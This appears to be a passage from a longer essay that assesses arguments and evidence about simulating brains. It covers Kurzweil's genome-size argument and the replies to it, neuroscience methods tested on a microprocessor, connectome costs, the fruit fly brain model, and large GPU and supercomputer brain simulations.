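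Some evidence suggests that small events can matter. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht (2008) in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed. But the brain is full of random disturbances and still works, so most of them cannot matter much. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that a model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model's behaviour would then be practically indistinguishable from what the original brain might have done.

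The comparison with computers may be too favourable. Engineers design chips so that the exact properties of a transistor don't affect the result of a calculation, but evolution was under no pressure to do the same. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, by Steven Byrnes, gives the example of a circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson designed in 1996 using simulated evolution. The circuit did its job, but it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips and seems to have relied on stray electromagnetic effects. A simulation of its logic alone would have failed. Byrnes suspects that evolution has used the side effects of neurons in similar ways.

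Most participants in the 2007 workshop expected whole brain emulation to need levels 4 to 6 (from spiking neurons down to concentrations of small molecules), but four disagreed. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. The other two thought that early emulations might need protein complexes and their positions in the cell (levels 8 and 9), although later ones could mostly work at level 4 or 5. Four is a sizeable minority, since Sandberg and Bostrom thank only 13 participants by name.

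An emulation has to reproduce a particular brain, so the workshop's view counts less against functional simulation than it may seem to. John Fiala, a participant, thought at least level 4 was necessary to capture what is specific to an individual. A program that only has to recognise faces as well as people do can leave those details out.

### Whether a region is simpler than a neuron

Kurzweil claims that "the design of a brain region is simpler than the design of a neuron". He argues by analogy with computers. The equations for one real transistor are complex, but a few formulas can describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers. A handful of pages can describe the instructions and registers of an entire computer.

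In his 2007 talk, Kurzweil added that the pancreas is simpler than one of its islet cells. He anticipated the objection that the pancreas is just a glob of cells while the brain has intricate circuits, and answered that the same principles apply. He said that as researchers find out how brain regions transform information, their models of those regions are not simple, but are much simpler than descriptions of single neurons.

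The comparison with the pancreas works partly because the artificial pancreas copies only one function. It regulates glucose, whereas the real organ also makes digestive enzymes. Doctors knew which inputs and outputs mattered for diabetes before engineers built anything. Researchers don't know this for most of the cortex, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect the understanding needed for accurate simulation to rise steeply at coarser levels. They think the computational functions of brain areas are probably "exceedingly multifaceted".

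Sandberg had earlier taken a position between these two. In a passage that Kurzweil used as the epigraph to his chapter, Sandberg said that neurons are complex inside but seem fairly simple as parts of a network. He called the cortex's local networks "a real mess" but said that the connections at the next level up are simpler again. If so, a description can become harder and then easier as a modeller moves to larger units, and the best level for one region may be a bad one for another.

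Part of the disagreement comes from the word "design", by which Kurzweil means the plan of a region before it has learned anything. A region that has learned French also contains a vocabulary, even if it learned the words by a simple rule. A functional simulation of the adult region must either include that knowledge or acquire it, so writing down the region's design is not enough.

### The argument from the genome

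Kurzweil's main evidence that the design is manageable is the small size of the genome. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, each of which carries two bits:

3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits, or roughly 800 million bytes.

Much of the human genome is repetition, including very many copies of a short sequence called Alu. Kurzweil estimates that compression would reduce the genome to 30 to 100 million bytes, less than the program for Microsoft Word. He estimates that slightly more than half of this describes the brain's initial state. His figure for the contents of an adult brain, 10^18 bits, is about a billion times larger.

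Kurzweil used the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed image generated by a very short formula, to explain how so little information could produce something so complex. He said the genome describes the cerebellum in a similar way, using only tens of thousands of bytes to specify the repeated module and the limits within which its copies may vary at random.

In August 2010, press reports of a talk by Kurzweil said that the brain's half of the compressed genome came to 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code, and that this might be enough to simulate a brain. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, replied that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when cells use them, not the brain's design. The brain takes shape as billions of cells interact with one another and with their surroundings, so a programmer who started from the genome would have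 to simulate all of development.

One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein that helps control cell growth. He estimated that Kurzweil's compression would reduce its 184 amino acids to about 12 bytes. Those bytes don't describe what the protein does, which researchers learned by altering one protein and measuring what happened to others.

Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed the genome as a way to reverse-engineer the brain. He had used its size as one of several arguments against the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, was unpersuaded. He wrote that the size of the seed doesn't limit the complexity of the result if later interactions add information to the process. Similarly, he argued, counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't reveal how much information it took to write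 Microsoft Word.

Kurzweil and Myers are each partly right. The processor's design does not contain Word because programmers supplied it from outside, so the analogy shows that outside input adds information. Kurzweil accepts that learning does this, and he had limited his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, a Skepticblog post that sides mostly with Myers, objects that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and seeing in depth requires experience with both eyes. But where development adds only chemistry and chance, a full description of the genome, the egg cell and the laws of chemistry would also describe the kind of brain they produce. In that sense, a small genome limits the complexity of the design.

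This limit is not much help to a programmer, because the shortest description of a system may need too much computation to run. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program could use them to play perfectly by searching every possible game. No computer could finish that search, so practical chess programs are much longer. Similarly, a program that grew a brain from its genome would have to simulate molecules, and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for simulations at those levels start at 10^25 FLOP/s. We can't infer from the genome's size how long a program would have to be to do the same job at 10^16 FLOP/s.

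Kurzweil also replied that the brain is repetitive. He said that the cerebellum repeats one module, and that the cortex repeats a more complex pattern-recognition module about a billion times. Only about 17 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are outside the cerebellum, so a module with a billion copies could have at most about 17 neurons. Myers agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays, but pointed out that every pyramidal neuron is also unique, in ways that matter and that the genome doesn't specify. He argued that a cortex of identical modules would not work even as a generic human brain, let alone as Kurzweil's own.

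Kurzweil acknowledged that the connections between modules contain information, but thought they were highly redundant too. The Skepticblog post replies that each copy of a module has its own meaningful pattern of connections to other regions. It grants that Kurzweil might be right about the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a fairly regular grid corresponding to the visual field. But this is one of the easiest regions to understand, and the regions that handle words or plans have no similar map.

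### Finding the description

A region may have a simple description that nobody knows how to discover. Kurzweil expects researchers to succeed because brain scanners were improving rapidly and researchers had already built working models, such as Watts's model of hearing. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil argues that software will develop fast in some sense, but does not measure its progress in years or compare it with the progress of hardware. Myers likewise complained that Kurzweil did not measure how much researchers already knew or how much they still needed to learn.

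Better scanners help only if researchers can turn the data into an explanation. Kurzweil compared the brain scanning of the time to engineers studying an unfamiliar computer with magnetic sensors around its case, which would show them roughly where and when things happened. If the engineers could place precise sensors on the circuits, they could follow each signal and describe in detail how the circuits work. He expected neuroscience to get similarly precise tools soon.

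Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out something very close to this thought experiment. They studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, identified its 3,510 transistors, worked out how they were connected and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated the booting of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal, and applied standard methods from neuroscience.

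| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped just one | No transistor is specific to a game; they do simple jobs such as addition |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors followed brightness closely | Those shown had no direct connection with it |
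| Averaging activity over parts of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether activity in one part predicts activity in another | Several real influences | The method also missed a real one |
| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that followed the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip processes information |

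These results matter for Kurzweil's argument because the processor satisfies the argument's other premises. It has clean scale separation, a short description in terms of registers and instructions, and parts that work together. Jonas and Kording also had complete data, but the methods did not recover the description that engineering students learn.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge limits to the comparison with the brain. Brains are analog and far more parallel, and a typical neuron has many more inputs than a transistor. The games also used many of the chip's functions at once. Removing transistors might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. But a processor has far fewer modules than a brain and no randomness, which should make it easier to study. Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

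The study also illustrates Moravec's point about fine-grained simulation. The wiring diagram did not explain the chip, but it was the first crucial step towards simulating it, and the simulation was good enough to run the games' software. However, it required so much computation that it was too slow to play a game for any reasonable length of time.

Byrnes thinks that neuroscientists often set themselves a harder task than AI researchers need to solve. His example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about thirty neurons that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. According to *The Idea of the Brain*, a history of neuroscience that he quotes, researchers have not fully explained how the ganglion functions, despite decades of work and an established wiring diagram. But the ganglion produces a rhythm, which a programmer can do with one line of code. Byrnes argues that if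 a circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and write a program that does it too, however strange the circuit's mechanism.

His argument depends on knowing which part of the circuit's behaviour is useful. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks contain evolved instincts. An instinct might have helped human ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499 others. No simple account would explain exactly when it operates, so a programmer could not reproduce it from a short description.

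Even if efficient programs for groups of neurons are possible, they may come too late to reduce the computing power needed for the first human-level machine. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second with 10^17 for simulating every neuron. Reaching the lower figure requires efficient substitutes for groups of about 1,000 neurons. Bostrom thought that researchers could probably design these once they could simulate simplified neurons and connect them as the brain does. But if they had to simulate a whole brain to learn how, they would have human-equivalent AI before they had the substitutes.

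On this view, researchers might need a larger computer to discover a program that later runs on a smaller one. The first system would then need more than Kurzweil's 10^16, even if 10^16 is plenty for the final version. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly wrote in 2008 that early emulations may need finer detail than later ones because nobody will yet know what is safe to leave out. Bostrom's 10^17 already assumes that simple standard units can replace neurons, which he described only as a good bet.

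### Joining the regions together

Kurzweil expects researchers to produce a working replica of each brain region as data become available, but he gives less attention to whether the replicas would work together, as they would need to in a model of the whole brain.

The first difficulty is deciding where to draw the boundaries between regions. Jonas and Kording note that engineers can name each module on the processor and state how its outputs depend on its inputs. Neuroscientists divide the brain by anatomy, but they disagree about the divisions and generally don't know how a region's outputs depend on its inputs.

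Errors can also build up. Suppose a signal passes through five regions and each model handles it correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the signal comes through correctly 77 per cent of the time. Feedback between regions could make this worse, since each model would receive inputs that its builders never tested.

A brain model assembled from regional models can probably tolerate some errors in them. Kurzweil points out that the brain organises itself, and that it stays intact as a whole even though people continually lose neurons. Regional models that can learn may adapt to one another's errors, which models with fixed behaviour cannot do. A design that includes learning may therefore be easier to assemble, even if each part is harder to build.

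A modeller could also mix levels, using coarse models for the regions people understand and fine ones for the rest. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for this, but a small amount of fine detail can account for most of the computation. With Kurzweil's figures, a neuron with full dendritic detail needs 2 × 10^8 operations per second. A machine performing 10^16 operations per second could run only 5 × 10^7 such neurons, or 0.05 per cent of the brain. If neurons fire once a second instead of 200 times, the share rises to 10 per cent. The total therefore depends far more on how many regions need fine models than on how little computation the coarse models use.

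### Copying how the brain learns

Byrnes instead proposes copying the brain's high-level algorithms and data structures, and leaving out implementation details such as spikes. He thinks the neocortex (most of the human cortex) is a fairly uniform learning machine. It finds patterns in its inputs, outputs and rewards, builds a predictive model from them, and uses the model to choose actions that bring more reward. A programmer who understood these algorithms could write them directly and let the program learn the rest, so nobody would have to extract a particular adult's knowledge from their synapses.

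This approach makes better use of the genome argument. The size of the genome may limit how complicated an inborn learning method can be, but not what the method learns. Bostrom thought in 1998 that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. He said the main way this could be wrong was if each mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn structure, since a few general rules would then not be enough.

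Byrnes claims that we already vaguely understand how the neocortex produces intelligence, though he calls this a gut feeling without much justification. He acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. He says this is partly because they want to know how every calculation works, while he wants to know only enough to build a machine with certain abilities.

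An estimate for this approach has to include the computation for learning, which Kurzweil's 10^16 leaves out. Twenty years of experience at 10^16 operations per second comes to about 6 × 10^24 operations. A program would need more if it learned less efficiently than a child.

### Testing a chosen level

Even before they understand the whole brain, researchers can test whether a model of one region leaves out too much. The simplest test is to build the model from one set of recordings and use it to predict the region's responses to new inputs. The region's responses vary even when the same input is repeated, so the model passes, at least for those inputs, if its errors are no larger than that variation.

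Accurate predictions alone are weak evidence for a model if the new inputs resemble the old ones. In the microprocessor study, some transistors followed the brightness of the screen without being directly involved in setting it, and a model based on that pattern might have failed on a fourth game. Changing the conditions is a harder test. A one-line program would produce the stomach circuit's normal rhythm, but researchers could also check whether the program's rhythm changes as the animal's does when they alter the signals that reach the circuit.

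Damage is another useful change. If removing part of a region impairs an animal in a particular way, disabling the corresponding part of the model should have a similar effect. The test has to suit the level of the model. If the model contains no individual neurons, the test could instead disable an input or a processing stage. Passing matters most for a model meant for studying injury or disease. A machine that only has to do the region's job might reasonably survive damage better than the brain does.

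Jonas and Kording describe a more demanding standard, under which we understand a region when we know its inputs, its outputs and how it transforms one into the other well enough to replace it with a synthetic part. They note that some engineers are pursuing this for sensory and memory systems. Replacement tests the model on the signals the rest of the brain sends, and shows whether the rest of the brain can use the model's output. It comes closest to testing what Kurzweil meant by functional simulation.

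Researchers can test whether a detail matters by giving identical inputs to two models of the same circuit, one with the detail and one without. Beniaguev and colleagues did this with a single simulated cell and found that removing its NMDA currents made it much easier to predict. Those currents therefore matter to the cell, but testing whether they matter to a region requires the same comparison in a network of such cells. The comparison must also run long enough to include learning, because two models can behave alike for a second but diverge over a week as their synapses change.

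Existing chips have enough computing power to run this kind of test on small circuits. The most detailed model needs 6 × 10^10 operations per second for 300 neurons, so a single V100 chip has the arithmetic speed to run it for about 500,000. The measurements that the detailed model needs are much harder to get. Without them, researchers cannot tell whether a difference between the two models reflects the brain or a wrong guess about the missing data.

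## Building a brain simulation and testing it

Simulating a whole brain takes six steps: mapping the wiring, recording the neurons' activity, choosing equations for the neurons, setting the parameters (the adjustable numbers in those equations), running the program, and comparing the result with the animal. No team has done all six thoroughly for any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons.

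The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the position for the five species it covers.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete nervous systems | About half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | One complete female brain, one complete male nervous system | Tens of thousands |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80 per cent of the brain |
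| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 2 per cent of its neurons proofread | Up to 1 million, in the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, 104 cells proofread | Thousands at best, in patients |

### Mapping the wiring

To make a connectome, researchers chemically preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice. Human proofreaders then look for places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or merged two neurons into one.

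Proofreading takes most of the labour. It took 33 person-years for the fly brain, or about 19 minutes per neuron. In the mouse cortex, it takes about 40 hours for the local branches of a single pyramidal neuron.

A finished connectome leaves out much of what a simulation needs. Electron microscope images show where the synapses are, but they reveal very little about which neurotransmitters the cells release, which receptors they have or how their ion channels are distributed. Researchers have to measure these properties separately or infer them from the shapes in the images.

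### What a mouse connectome would cost

A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, proofreading it would cost another $7–21 billion, and the work would take up to 17 years. Schons, the physician who led the project behind the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, cites these figures in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). He now thinks the job could take about five years and cost $100 million, although later in the essay he estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions and subsequent ones in the tens of millions.

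He bases this on three advances. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a polymer until an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses. The nonprofit E11 Bio labels neurons with combinations of proteins, so that each has its own colour code. PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, rejects tracings that don't look like real neurons, so people have less to correct.

The effect of PATHFINDER is easy to check roughly. Schons says that it can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If this means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take

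5 × 10^11 ÷ 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* assumes that outsourced proofreading costs $10 an hour, which brings the total to $74 million. PATHFINDER reportedly makes proofreading 84 times faster, so the same work would cost about $6 billion without it, close to the bottom of the 2023 range.

A total in the low hundreds of millions of dollars therefore seems reasonable if PATHFINDER works as well on a whole brain as it did in its developers' tests. Those tests used high-quality images from one type of microscope and were reported in a preprint. A total of $100 million is harder to defend because the 2023 report expected imaging alone to cost two to three times as much, so it also depends on the newer microscopy. E11 Bio has demonstrated its labels on about 0.01 cubic millimetres, a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. An American government programme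 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

Schons multiplies by a thousand to estimate that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. The raw images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage in the whole world in 2025. Compression can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128 without harming the tracing, so labour and microscopes are larger problems than storage.

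### Recording what neurons do

Wiring alone doesn't determine how strongly or how fast neurons respond, so researchers also record living animals. In calcium imaging, they genetically alter neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. This covers many cells, but the glow changes too slowly to reveal every spike. Electrodes record spikes with millisecond precision, but only from hundreds or a few thousand neurons at a time.

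The largest mouse recordings cover a million neurons about twice a second, or two million readings per second. Schons estimates that recording the whole mouse brain would require 200 readings per second from each of 70 million neurons. That is 14 billion readings per second, 7,000 times as many. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that single-neuron recording of whole mammalian brains will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, because tissue scatters light and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. It also says that complete coverage of a human brain is permanently out of reach.

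Recording brain activity in small animals is difficult for different reasons. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. The best recordings of freely moving worms therefore capture less than a third of their neurons. In flies, air-filled breathing tubes run through the brain and blur the image.

Even a complete recording would show only which neurons are active together. To learn which neurons influence others, experimenters have to switch individual neurons on or off, usually with light, and see how the rest respond. The fly connectome makes this more practical because it shows that only about 0.01 per cent of possible pairs of neurons are connected.

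### Choosing equations and setting their parameters

The equations can be as simple as an integrate-and-fire model or as detailed as a model of the ion channels in each compartment of a cell, and each process they include adds parameters. Schons estimates that a simple neuron has 100 to 10,000 parameters, which would give a mouse brain 7 billion to 700 billion. The largest mouse recordings cover only one neuron in 70, and an hour of recording gives 7,200 readings per neuron, taken too slowly to show individual spikes.

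Researchers used to adjust parameters by hand until a simulated neuron's voltage looked like a real one's. Later they used genetic algorithms, which generate many sets of parameters, keep those that match the recordings best, vary them and repeat. More recent simulators calculate how each parameter affects the error and adjust them all together, as engineers do when they train neural networks. Whichever method researchers use, quite different sets of parameters can produce the same recording, so a model with the wrong set may fit every measurement so far and still fail when conditions change.

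One way around the shortage of measurements is to infer function from structure. Holler and colleagues (2021) found that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, so researchers could estimate strength from an image instead of measuring it with an electrode. Another way is to train the parameters on a task. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) wired a network of about 45,000 model neurons like part of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in films. The network reproduced several known properties of the real cells. The simplest way is to give every neuron the same parameters, so that neurons differ only in how they are wired.

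### A fruit fly brain with one free parameter

The last approach produced the best-tested model of a whole brain so far, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The model includes 127,400 of the roughly 140,000 neurons in the fly's brain. Its inputs are the connectome and a prediction of each neuron's neurotransmitter, which determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.

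Each neuron i has a voltage v and an incoming signal g:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) ÷ T

dg_i/dt = −g_i ÷ τ

When neuron j fires, g_i jumps by w_ji, which is the number of synapses from j to i multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, with a minus sign if j is inhibitory. This input then fades over about τ = 5 milliseconds, and the voltage follows it more slowly (T = 20 milliseconds). The neuron rests at −52 millivolts, and when its voltage reaches −45 it fires and resets. With these numbers, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses are activated at once, or more if their signals are spread out in time.

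Shiu and colleagues took all the other values from earlier studies and adjusted only the 0.275-millivolt value. They set it so that strongly activating the sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis to feed, at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical junctions, neuropeptides, and internal states such as hunger. Its connections never change, so it cannot learn. All its neurons are silent until the experimenter activates some of them.

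The tests covered two behaviours, extending the proboscis and grooming the antennae. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the researchers shuffled the connection weights at random, it fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring. They also activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would do nothing, 4 had some effect.

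That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 per cent. But most types of neuron had no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The model was right in 91 per cent of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, and in 84 per cent of the 58 that were not part of this screen. Those 58 tests are also more informative. For example, researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding unless the sugar was very strong. Experiments confirmed both parts of the prediction.

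Some of the errors have likely explanations. One cell type, Phantom, triggers feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the model that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another type, Usnea, seems to work through neuropeptides, which the model does not include.

These are strong results for such a simple model, but they concern short reflexes. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, less than 0.4 per cent of the total. Nobody has tested whether the same equations could reproduce courtship or a learned preference, and they could not reproduce the process of learning unless the connections could change.

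### Connecting a model to a body

An animal's movements change what it senses next, so a harder test is to let a model control a simulated body. Engineers have built good simulated bodies for the fly. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the NeuroMechFly model has 65 body segments and can follow a scent while avoiding obstacles. One version used the visual network by Lappalainen and colleagues to follow another fly. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network to make a similar body walk and fly like a real fly, including making rapid turns in the air. The network did not have a fly's wiring and learned from recorded movements and rewards.

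Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, says it has connected his brain model to the NeuroMechFly body. The company's account, quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, should carry less weight than the *Nature* paper because Eon is describing its own demonstration. The account also gives the brain model's accuracy as 95 per cent, which matches the result for the screen of 106 cell types, but the overall result was 91 per cent.

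A simulated fly's realistic walk may come more from the software linking its brain to its body than from the connectome. Shiu and colleagues explain that their connectome contains only some of the neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and the circuits that move a fly's legs are in its nerve cord, outside the mapped volume. Other software must therefore turn the brain model's output into steps. To test how much the connectome contributes, researchers would need to shuffle the brain's connections again and check whether the walking gets worse.

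Several worm models simulate the neurons, body and surroundings together, and reproduce basic behaviours. Models of larval zebrafish that include a body reproduce the reflex of swimming along with a moving background.

ZAPBench (2025), one of the first standard tests of how well programs predict brain activity, also uses the fish. A program receives 10 seconds of activity from about 70,000 neurons in one fish and must predict the next 30 seconds. Its score is its average error per neuron. Researchers have scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, so they will be able to check whether knowing its wiring improves the predictions. Zador and colleagues (2023) proposed judging behaviour instead. A virtual animal would pass if its exploration, learning and responses to threats were indistinguishable from a real animal's, but nobody has developed this into a working benchmark.

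### A model with as many neurons as a human brain

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), Lu, Du and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time applies to the highest firing rate.

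No complete map of the connections between neurons in a human brain exists, so the team inferred the wiring from scans of one of the authors. They divided his brain into about 24,000 small cubes and assigned neurons to each in proportion to its grey matter, as measured by MRI. A second kind of MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, gave the probability of a connection between any two cubes. The program then connected individual neurons at random according to those probabilities.

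The published total for the model is 47.8 trillion synapses, or just under 600 per neuron, which Schons considers five to ten times too few. The model may have only half as many. Lu and colleagues give averages of 1,000 inputs per neuron in most of the brain and 100 in the cerebellum, which add up to only 24 trillion. The published total may count each connection twice, once for each of two types of receptor.

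Fitting was equally indirect, because the scanner provided only one measurement of blood oxygen every 0.8 seconds for each cube, which contains 3.6 million neurons on average. The team assumed that neurons of one type in one cube draw their synaptic strengths from the same distribution, and fitted these distributions on a smaller network of 200 million neurons. The resulting signals had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the resting brain. But the team had used those same brain signals for fitting, so the match is weak evidence that individual neurons behave correctly.

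In a second experiment, the author rated 30 pictures by how pleasant he found them. The team used his brain scans to work out what current to inject into the model's visual area to reproduce the activity there, without giving the simulation the pictures themselves, and let the activity spread. The simulated activity had a correlation of 0.98 with his real brain activity in the visual area, but an average of 0.53 across the whole brain. A separate formula, trained on his real brain activity and his ratings, converted the simulated activity into predicted ratings. These had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings, so they accounted for about a third of the variation.

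The Fudan model is therefore a long way from simulating a human mind. A person's memories and skills depend at least partly on which neurons connect to which and how strongly, and the program set both at random within broad limits. Shuffling the fly model's weights stopped it from working, although the number of neurons stayed the same. The Fudan model also has no synaptic learning, so it could not acquire skills from experience as a child does. Lu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and present the work mainly as a platform for experiments. The simulation does show that a machine can hold and update 86 billion simple neurons.

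### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The largest detailed simulation of 2025 covers less of a brain but represents each neuron much more fully. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented it at the supercomputing conference SC25. The University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo led the work with the Allen Institute in Seattle. The simulation has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). That is nearly 3,000 synapses per neuron, about five times the Fudan model's average. The program models each neuron as a branching tree of compartments and calculates the voltage and the flow of ions in each compartment.

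The simulation ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes, according to GEN. The blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. The neurons' properties and the connections between regions came from two Allen Institute databases, according to ScienceBlog's *A Virtual Mouse Brain Lights Up a New Frontier*, because nobody has a connectome of the mouse cortex.

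The published run shows the cortex at rest. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part, told GeekWire that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He thinks simulations on the scale of a monkey brain are now technically possible, but that making them realistic would take much more experimental data.

An older model of part of the rat's cortex has been tested more against biological data. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes 4.2 million detailed neurons. The model's builders connected neurons wherever their simulated axons and dendrites came close enough, then removed some connections to match measured densities. The model reproduced the timing of some real responses to touch, and silencing chosen neurons had effects like those in animals. But closeness only roughly predicts which neurons really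 connect, so the model may lack more specific wiring patterns that matter for what the cortex does.

### Memory and data movement

Memory capacity or the speed of moving data often limits brain simulations before arithmetic does. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The table multiplies these values by the number of neurons, using the mouse values for humans too. It then divides the total memory by the 288 gigabytes on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a current high-end GPU.

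| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (FLOP/s) | 2 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Memory | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes |
| GPUs needed to hold the memory | 4 to 8 | 4,500 to 9,000 |
| Schons's estimate of GPUs | 20 | 20,000 |

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that one such GPU is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain but has far too little memory to store the simulation's parameters. Schons expects that even 20,000 GPUs would run a human brain simulation slowly, because they would spend most of their time moving data. His estimates assume that the mouse simulation needs 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 50 to 100 times the report's central figure. The two sources agree on how much memory it needs, so the computing speed required is less certain than the memory.

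*Digital Twin Brain* reports that each GPU in the Fudan machine has 16 gigabytes of memory and can read one terabyte per second, so reading the whole memory once takes 16 milliseconds. The simulation advances in steps of one millisecond. If every step used every stored number, reading alone would make the program 16 times slower than a brain. A real program can skip synapses that receive no spike, but it must also send spikes to thousands of other GPUs and wait for the slowest to finish.

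The arithmetic was much less demanding. Suppose each neuron needs 50 operations per step, ten times as many as the simplest integrate-and-fire model needs, to cover its four types of synapse and some random noise. Then 86 billion neurons need 4.3 × 10^15 operations per second, and delivering the spikes adds less than a tenth. Each GPU's share is about 3 × 10^11 operations per second, or 0.3 per cent of what a V100 can perform.

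By this count, a machine with Kurzweil's 10^16 operations per second should run the Fudan model at more than twice the speed of a real brain. The actual machine ran it 65 times slower than a real brain, and Schons attributes the delay mainly to communication between the GPUs. Kurzweil's figure was for programs that do the job of whole brain regions, and such programs might store and send far less data. But a forecast based on operations per second alone can give only the earliest date at which a simulation might run in real time. To predict the actual date, the forecaster also needs to know the size of the memory, how fast it can be read, and the traffic between processors.

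### Whether data or the level of detail is the main obstacle

Good simulations of small brains don't exist, and Schons thinks the main obstacle is getting the data to set the parameters. He argues that neither computing power nor memory is the reason. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has, and the worm's wiring has been public since 1986.

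The alternative, following from Kurzweil's approach, is that the hard part is choosing what to represent. The worm also fits this view. Shiu and colleagues cite a study in which the worm's wiring was a poor predictor of how activity spreads between neurons, apparently because some signals travel outside the synapses. More precise synaptic strengths would not fix a model that leaves out those signals.

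The fly model's mistakes include both kinds of problem, missing data and too little detail in the model. Fixing the Phantom error probably requires new measurements, to give neurons realistic resting activity, but no new type of equation. Fixing the Usnea error probably requires a finer level of detail that includes neuropeptides. But one set of simple equations got most of the tested predictions right once a good connectome was available, which suggests that better data can achieve a lot before anyone has to settle how detailed the model must be.

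For simulations built from neurons, Schons is therefore probably right about the present. Researchers also need data to choose the level, because only experiments can settle that choice. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends collecting every kind of measurement from the same small animals and finding out which measurements improve the models. Schons thinks about $100 million could pay for this, and that an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could follow within three to eight years. His view applies much less to functional simulation, where a programmer has to know what a region does, which a full set of synaptic strengths would not reveal.

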